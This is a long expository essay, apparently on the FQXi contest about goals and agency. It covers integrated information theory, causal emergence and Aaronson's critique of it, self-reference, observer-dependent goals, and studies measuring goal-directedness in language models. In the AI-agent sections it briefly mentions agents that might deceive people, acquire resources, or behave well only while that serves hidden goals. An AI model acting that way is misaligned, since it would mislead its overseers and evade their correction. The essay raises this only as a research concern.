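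Some of the tests have gone well. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) cites a clinical method that reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states, including under anaesthesia, by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring the complexity of the response. The method doesn't calculate Φ, which is feasible only for very small networks because the number of states and partitions grows exponentially. Its success supports the broad idea that consciousness needs both integration and a large repertoire of states, but many newer theories now claim to account for that too. In 2025, researchers were still testing a more distinctive prediction, that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could still fire.

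The reply helps less with goals, because a person can confirm from the inside that they want a cup of tea, but an animat can't report anything. Albantakis later evolved animats that ran mazes, work that Becker (2022) described for FQXi in *Mind and Machine*. The best animats all behaved alike, though some had feedforward brains and others had feedback, and only some proposed measures of autonomy distinguished them. Those measures detect a difference in wiring, but testing more animats won't settle whether that difference makes one animat's behaviour more its own, because the answer depends on which theory one accepts.

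### Measuring goals by behaviour

Researchers who study AI agents often start from behaviour, as this is what they need to predict. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They wanted to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully apply itself, and their score is

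GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so two chosen at random make a 15 cm tower on average. Suppose a model choosing from five blocks would average 17.4 cm if it measured as well as it can, but actually averages 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

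Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's capabilities by testing the parts of a task separately. Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experimenters also supply the goal, a limitation that remains with newer models, so the score measures only how fully a model pursues a goal it was given.

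Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal representations. They asked it to move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. They generated ten grids for each combination, and the agent made ten attempts at each grid.

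On open grids every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that behaviour meets the definition of goal-directed.

In a variation with keys, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So even in a toy world, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone exactly what the agent is pursuing.

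Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly, blurring the walls but usually placing the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, though with only four possible moves, some would be right on the reconstructed grid by chance.

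Albantakis's complaint about R also applies to the probe, because the model may not use a map that researchers can extract from it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by altering the model's internal activity. Altering a single layer at the places where they had read the map did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and then only at certain positions in the text. They regard the causal link as an open problem. Their work comes out of AI safety, so its resemblance to the contest essay is not a sign of influence.

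They also give a practical reason for looking inside a system. A system with the wrong goals might behave well as long as good behaviour served those goals, and a purely behavioural test would miss this. Rajcic and Søgaard, who are even more sceptical, argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents interact.

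### The computer underneath

Marshall and colleagues ask whether a machine's hardware forms a unified system, rather than looking for a map or a plan inside it. This continues the work behind the contest essay, since Albantakis is one of the four authors and had thanked the other three for their comments in 2017.

They compare a network of four units with a 117-unit model of a conventional computer that simulates the network. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the network but goes through the same sequence of states. The four units form a single integrated whole with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has no integrated information and breaks up into 24 small clusters, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers change the simulated network, its causal structure changes substantially, while the computer's stays much the same. Grouping the computer's units into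 larger components doesn't make it resemble the network either.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that the functions computers perform do not make them conscious. They leave open whether other hardware could be conscious, such as neuromorphic chips, which are designed to imitate nervous systems. Their essay was one of three to share IONS's Linda G. O'Bryant Noetic Sciences Research Prize in November 2025. The prize is weak support for their argument because the organisers would not consider proposals that treat consciousness as an illusion.

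The animats exist only as simulations on a computer. If a computer does not take on the causal structure of whatever it simulates, then running the feedback animat does not create a unified system in the hardware. Albantakis's comparison still holds for the two designs, and for any robots built with brains wired in the same way. By the same reasoning, a language model on conventional chips would lack the unity she requires, however many loops its software contains.

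Marshall and colleagues write about consciousness, so concluding that such a model has no goals of its own requires a further claim from the 2017 essay, that only a causally unified system can have intrinsic goals. The claim is plausible if goals have to matter to someone, but its test for unity comes from a theory that is far from established. The claim also makes little difference to safety. Everitt and colleagues worry about agents that deceive people or acquire resources in pursuit of a goal, and an agent with a Φ of zero could do either.

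### A lower threshold for agency

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti try to define agency without consciousness. They cite Albantakis's contest essay and had a grant from FQXi. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. The model can be very crude; sorting incoming data into categories is enough.

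They place this definition between two others. In a 2020 paper, Rovelli allows any interacting physical system to be an agent, which they think makes the term too broad to be useful. Tononi and Albantakis require at least a minimal degree of consciousness, which they think is too strict. They agree with Albantakis that an agent's parts must interact, but they want agency to come in degrees, from simple sorting, through feedback between models, to imagining situations that have never occurred.

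A language model that uses even a rough map of a grid to choose its moves would easily qualify. A single electron might also qualify, if it can categorise its surroundings by its position and spin. Barzegar and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but they keep the low threshold and rely on the higher levels to distinguish an electron from a person.

Their definition also makes agency depend on how one describes a system. An atom may qualify as an agent if a theory treats it as a collection of particles, but not if the theory treats it as a single object. Both an ant and its colony can be agents, depending on which of them one is studying. Barzegar and colleagues are happy with this, but their definition therefore can't be used to determine whether an agent's goals are intrinsic in Albantakis's sense, since she wanted a border that exists whether or not anyone draws it.

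## Goals that appear at a larger scale or to an observer

If an atom is an agent under one description but not under another, goals may depend on how people describe the world. Three other prizewinners examined the effects of changing the description. Erik Hoel argues that a larger-scale description can reveal causes that a more detailed one misses. Simon DeDeo argues that larger scales give the world the memory that aims require. Inés Samengo argues that goals appear only once an observer has chosen suitable variables.

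All three rely on *coarse-graining*, describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables so that many detailed states count as one. Ten neurons that can each fire or stay silent have 1,024 possible patterns. Recording only how many are firing reduces these to 11 states, one of which, "six firing", covers 210 patterns. Temperature is similar, since a huge number of arrangements of molecules all count as 20 degrees. Hoel thinks coarse-graining can do more than simplify, though most scientists would call it a useful simplification that throws information away.

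### Eight states or two

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, the paper behind his contest essay, uses a measure called *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the number of bits that the present state then provides about the next one:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | present state)

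H is entropy, which here measures uncertainty in bits. Setting the states, as in Albantakis's calculations, separates causes from correlations. Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which could predict air conditioner sales in July without affecting them.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. From the eighth, it stays where it is. If the experimenter tries all eight equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is 3 bits. Knowing that the system is in state 8 removes all the uncertainty, but knowing that it is in one of the other seven still leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average left over is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so EI is about 0.54 bits. (Hoel's paper has 0.55.)

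We can group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B. Each always leads to itself. If the experimenter tries A and B equally often, the present state provides 1 bit of information about the next. The coarser description has fewer states but a higher EI, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*.

He compares grouping states to using an error-correcting code. On a noisy telephone line, a speaker who uses a few very distinct words may get more across than one who uses many similar ones. Grouping states can likewise raise EI, because it ignores differences that noise would wipe out anyway. It can also raise EI in a deterministic system if several states lead to the same next state.

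### From larger scales to Romeo

Hoel's contest essay borrows William James's contrast between Romeo and iron filings. A barrier stops filings that are drawn to a magnet, but Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel says that causal emergence makes the description of someone as an agent "really real", rather than shorthand for what the atoms do. If you knew only the state of a person's atoms at noon, you might have no idea what state the atoms would be in at midnight, but knowing the person's habits would let you say that the person would be asleep.

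Hoel thinks that the same method might pick out rocks, tsunamis and planets, so being picked out this way can't be enough to make something an agent. He also says that Romeo's brain gets some of its causal structure from its environment. In the discussion of Hoel's *Agent above, atom below*, Tommaso Bolognesi, another prizewinner, asked what this meant. Hoel gave the example of a network whose signals run only from inputs to outputs. Connecting the outputs back to the inputs lets later events in the network influence earlier stages, and its causal structure becomes richer. Romeo's surroundings make this connection for him, since what he does affects what he sees next. Hoel said he had lacked the space to define this kind of goal-directed causation formally.

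Hoel's loop is also hard to reconcile with Albantakis's account of the animats. She counts only feedback inside the brain, whereas his loop runs out through the muscles and back through the eyes. By his standard, even her feedforward animat might gain causal structure from its environment.

Hoel told Bolognesi that causal emergence can't occur in a fully reversible system taken as a whole, because each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, which leaves no uncertainty to remove. This is another difficulty for the theory, because physicists usually take the fundamental laws to be reversible. Some of them also object that "noise" is only a name for whatever a model leaves out. Albantakis, who helped to develop the theory, replied in Quanta that a single description of the whole universe would not identify any of the separate things in it. That is a good reason to study parts of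 the universe, but causal emergence then depends on where one draws the borders of those parts.

### The problem of weights

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta that the most orthodox reductionist could accept almost everything in Hoel's essay. A reductionist can say that someone scratched their nose because it itched and still hold that particles and their laws determine everything the nose does. A few days later, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he went through the mathematics and concluded that the gain in information was a "normalization trick".

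The trouble is that Hoel's two calculations weight the states differently. Trying all eight states equally often means trying A seven times as often as B. Trying A and B equally often means putting the system in state 8 half the time, and in each of the others only one time in fourteen. If we use the same weights at both scales, the difference disappears:

| How often the experimenter tries each state | EI-type information, eight states | Same measure, two groups |
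|---|---|---|
| All eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| A and B equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison has to stay within one row, and that the coarse description can then never do better than the detailed one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out which group it belongs to.

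Hoel had anticipated part of this objection in the 2016 paper, where he suggested that nature itself might supply inputs that match the larger scale. Aaronson replied that nature might supply many other distributions too. Hoel sent him a five-page response, but Aaronson stood by the criticism.

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised a different problem in *Causal Emergence* (2022), arguing that Hoel's large-scale interventions are ambiguous. An instruction to put a system in group A doesn't specify which of the group's detailed states to use, and this matters if those states have different effects. They also show that grouping states and then dropping a variable can give a different result from dropping the variable first.

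Hoel gave his best defence of his weights later, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He points out that if weights always had to match across scales, anyone testing how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each, which nobody does. The example justifies trying "on" and "off" equally often, but not comparing the result with an experiment that used other weights.

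The 2025 paper therefore changes the measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), by Renzo Comolatti and Hoel, had already reported causal emergence under a dozen measures of causation, many of them based on how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. The new theory builds on sufficiency and necessity. One version of its measure amounts to dividing the information by the maximum for a system with that many states. With all eight states equally likely, the detailed description carries 0.54 bits out of a possible 3, which gives 0.18. The grouped description carries the same 0.54 bits out of a possible 1, which gives 0.54, so there is now a gain even when the weights match.

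But it has become a gain in efficiency. The grouped description makes fuller use of its two states, which may well be why scientists prefer such descriptions, but it contains no information that the detailed one lacks. Another of Hoel's examples also supports Aaronson's diagnosis. When eight states fall into two equal groups of four, with random jumps inside each group, the old measure gives 1 bit at both scales. Hoel presents this as a failure to detect a real case of emergence, but Aaronson would predict the same result, because weighting equal groups equally is the same as weighting their members equally.

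The new theory follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and measures what each step adds, rather than looking for one winning scale. Its results depend on the chosen path. Abel Jansma and Hoel address this limitation in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) by working with a whole lattice of groupings. In his blog post *Now published*, Hoel admits that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws", and proposes that free will requires a person's psychological states to contribute more to their behaviour than the smaller scales do. He has not yet shown that any real brain meets this requirement.

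### Why nobody can predict the blackboard

DeDeo told Quanta that it seemed right to treat mental states as causes. In *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum*, DeDeo (2017) asks why it is so hard to derive them from physics. He notes that a physicist at a blackboard can work out that thin gas will collapse into stars, and even roughly how heavy the stars should be, but not that there will be blackboards or people to write on them. He finds similar gaps between chemistry and life, and between individuals and societies, and attributes them to self-reference.

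DeDeo starts with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. The whole library is easy to describe, and a robot could easily fetch every book containing the word "Shakespeare". But he argues that no rule could pick out all the books about Shakespeare that make sense. To judge whether a book makes sense, a reader has to reason about it, and a system that can reason well enough can also operate on a description of itself.

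Such systems run into paradoxes. For example, the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in under a thousand words" names that number in twelve words. The solution is to accept that no machine can find the shortest description of every number.

Alan Turing's 1936 result shows how self-reference blocks prediction. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour, then runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

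DeDeo thinks biologists face the same kind of problem in predicting what a molecule that can copy and modify itself will lead to. They can learn a great deal about *E. coli* once they have some, but they can't map out in advance all the forms of life that such molecules make possible.

Theorems like Turing's make DeDeo's gap plausible, but they don't prove that the origin of life on Earth was unpredictable. They are about infinitely many cases, and the Earth is finite. In principle, someone could read every book up to a certain length and list the sensible ones. DeDeo accepts this, but says that such a list would not give us the insight we want from a rule. He also accepts that nobody has a good general account of how an impossible problem becomes a merely difficult one when the number of cases is finite. And even Turing's result allows people to predict what many particular programs will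 do.

### Memory from blurring

The second half of DeDeo's essay is about how self-reference could arise. Self-reference needs memory, and in DeDeo's sense the fundamental laws have none. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, which is the second derivative of position with respect to time. A theorem that Mikhail Ostrogradsky published in 1850 explains why physicists don't find higher derivatives in fundamental laws. Laws with higher derivatives would generally be unstable, because some particles could gain energy without limit while others went into ever deeper energy "debt".

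Yet people in a lift can feel jerk, the third derivative of position. According to DeDeo, they do so with the help of memory. A pendulum hanging from the roof of a car shows the car's acceleration directly, but measuring jerk requires filming the pendulum and comparing two moments. The nervous system must do something similar.

Coarse-graining can introduce memory without a nervous system. Take a system that goes through three states in a fixed cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. The present state is enough to predict the next, so the detailed law needs no memory. Now suppose an observer can't distinguish 1 from 2 and calls them both "low", and calls 3 "high". The observer sees low, low, high, low, low, high. If the present state is low, the next could be either, so the observer has to remember the previous one to predict the next. If the previous state was high, the next will be low, and if it was low,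 the next will be high.

Physicists use *renormalization* to average systematically over small-scale details. The resulting laws can contain the higher derivatives that fundamental laws can't, and an instability in such a law only means that the approximation has stopped working. DeDeo suggests that such averaging may have been the first source of memory in the universe, and that cell walls, neurons and stories later did more of this averaging.

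The three-state cycle also shows how far this is from a mind, because its "memory" is just the detail the observer ignored, and nothing in the system stores or reads it. DeDeo's colleague Paul Livingston asked whether self-reference likewise exists only under a certain description. DeDeo replied that we could in principle redescribe everything in more basic terms, but would do much worse at explaining, say, how a pile of letters crossed the Atlantic. This is a good defence of the larger-scale description, but Aaronson could agree with all of it.

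DeDeo says that self-reference also needs densely connected structures with an effectively unlimited memory, which a universe of billiard balls without gravity would never produce. He regards memory and self-reference as necessary but not sufficient for meaning, and leaves the biochemistry to others. His essay shows how laws without memory can allow memory to appear, but not that a self-referring memory was likely or which goals its owner would have.

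### Eight starts and one end

Samengo (2017) is the most willing of the three to say that goals depend on the observer. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* begins with the fact that goal-directed systems reach the same end from many different starting points. A self-driving car, for example, gets to the stadium car park from anywhere in the city.

Suppose that the car is equally likely to start from any of eight places. The entropy of its position is

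H = −Σ p log₂ p = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

When a car always ends up in the same car park, the entropy of its final position is zero. Samengo argues that goal-directed behaviour always lowers entropy in this way, and that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy is lowered.

But the laws of physics are ultimately reversible, so two different states of the whole world can never turn into the same state. If the eight starting states differ only in the car's position, there must still be eight different states at the end. The car's position is now the same in all of them, so they must differ in something else, such as the car's memory, its battery or the heat it has given off. The 3 bits have moved into variables that the observer isn't tracking.

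Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas sees its entropy fall, and could say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from. If the observer counts the demon's memory as part of the system, the total entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears.

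Whether there is a goal depends on where the observer draws the border around the system. We say a plant grows because we count this spring's shoots as part of it, but not the leaves it dropped last autumn. To reach its goal repeatedly, an agent also needs a steady supply of order and somewhere to put its waste. Samengo calls this a metabolism in a broad sense, even for a machine.

Samengo's test makes goals very easy to ascribe. A cup of tea loses entropy as it cools, and it ends up at room temperature however hot it was at the start, so an observer could say that reaching room temperature is its goal. She replies that observers ascribe goals only when the resulting predictions are good enough and the source of the order is either hidden from them or too much effort to track. It is much easier to predict a dog by supposing that it wants to bury a bone than by following all its neurons, while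 the physics of the tea is simple enough to use directly.

Samengo also raises an obvious objection to her own view, that it relies too heavily on the observer and too little on the world. Evolution seems to have produced increasingly sophisticated agents, and it is hard to believe that observers are responsible for this. She answers that the world and the observer both contribute. When a process brings many different starting states to similar end states, it creates order that another process can use. Replicating molecules can lead to cells in this way, and cells to animals. This happens whether or not anyone is watching, but only an observer divides it into agents.

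I think the reply can go further than Samengo takes it.

The observer who chooses the border still can't choose whether entropy falls inside it. Samengo insists on checking this over repeated trials, because a car that reaches the stadium once may just have been pointing the right way.

The observer is harder to explain. Samengo holds that ascribing goals is itself goal-directed behaviour, which brains evolved because it helps them predict the world. If goals exist only for observers, the observer's own goal seems to need another observer, much like the inner readers that Szangolies wanted to get rid of. Samengo suggests that the self is a compressed model that a brain makes of how it works, so the observer and the observed are in the same head. She doesn't know whether they are the same thing, and says she can't offer a finished account.

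### Living matter

Sara Walker, a physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University, approaches the problem through the origin of life. The title of her prizewinning essay, *Bio from Bit*, adapts the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", the idea that physical things derive from information. DeDeo credits Walker and Paul Davies with showing that self-reference is important to life's origin. In 2017, Walker told Quanta that she hoped measures such as effective information would help define a scale from non-life to life, with viruses somewhere in the middle. In work with Giulio Tononi's group on real and artificial cell cycles, she had found early signs that integrated information might be associated with being alive.

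However, this approach risks changing the question. FQXi asked about aims and intentions, and a measure of life doesn't necessarily measure either. A dormant seed is alive but does little to reach a goal, and Samengo's self-driving car heads for the stadium without being alive.

George Ellis, a South African cosmologist, won the community prize for an essay that looks for the answer in biomolecules, where larger-scale conditions can influence how physical processes unfold. For example, ion channels in nerve cells are proteins that open or close according to the voltage across the cell's membrane, which depends on many ions at once. When a channel opens, ions can flow through it. The same laws apply to every ion, but what happens next depends on the state of the whole membrane, which in turn depends on what the animal has just seen or heard.

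Ellis calls this kind of influence "top-down causation". Hoel objects in his 2016 paper that the term covers too many different things, from a wheel rolling downhill to mental causation, and that the examples often leave the scales loosely defined. Ellis, though, described Hoel's paper to Quanta as "very significant". A reductionist would point out that the positions of the ions determine the membrane's voltage. Ellis can accept that and still say that the channel explains how a cell can respond differently to different circumstances, which the laws alone don't. To explain why those responses tend to keep the animal alive, we also need the history of natural selection that produced the channel.
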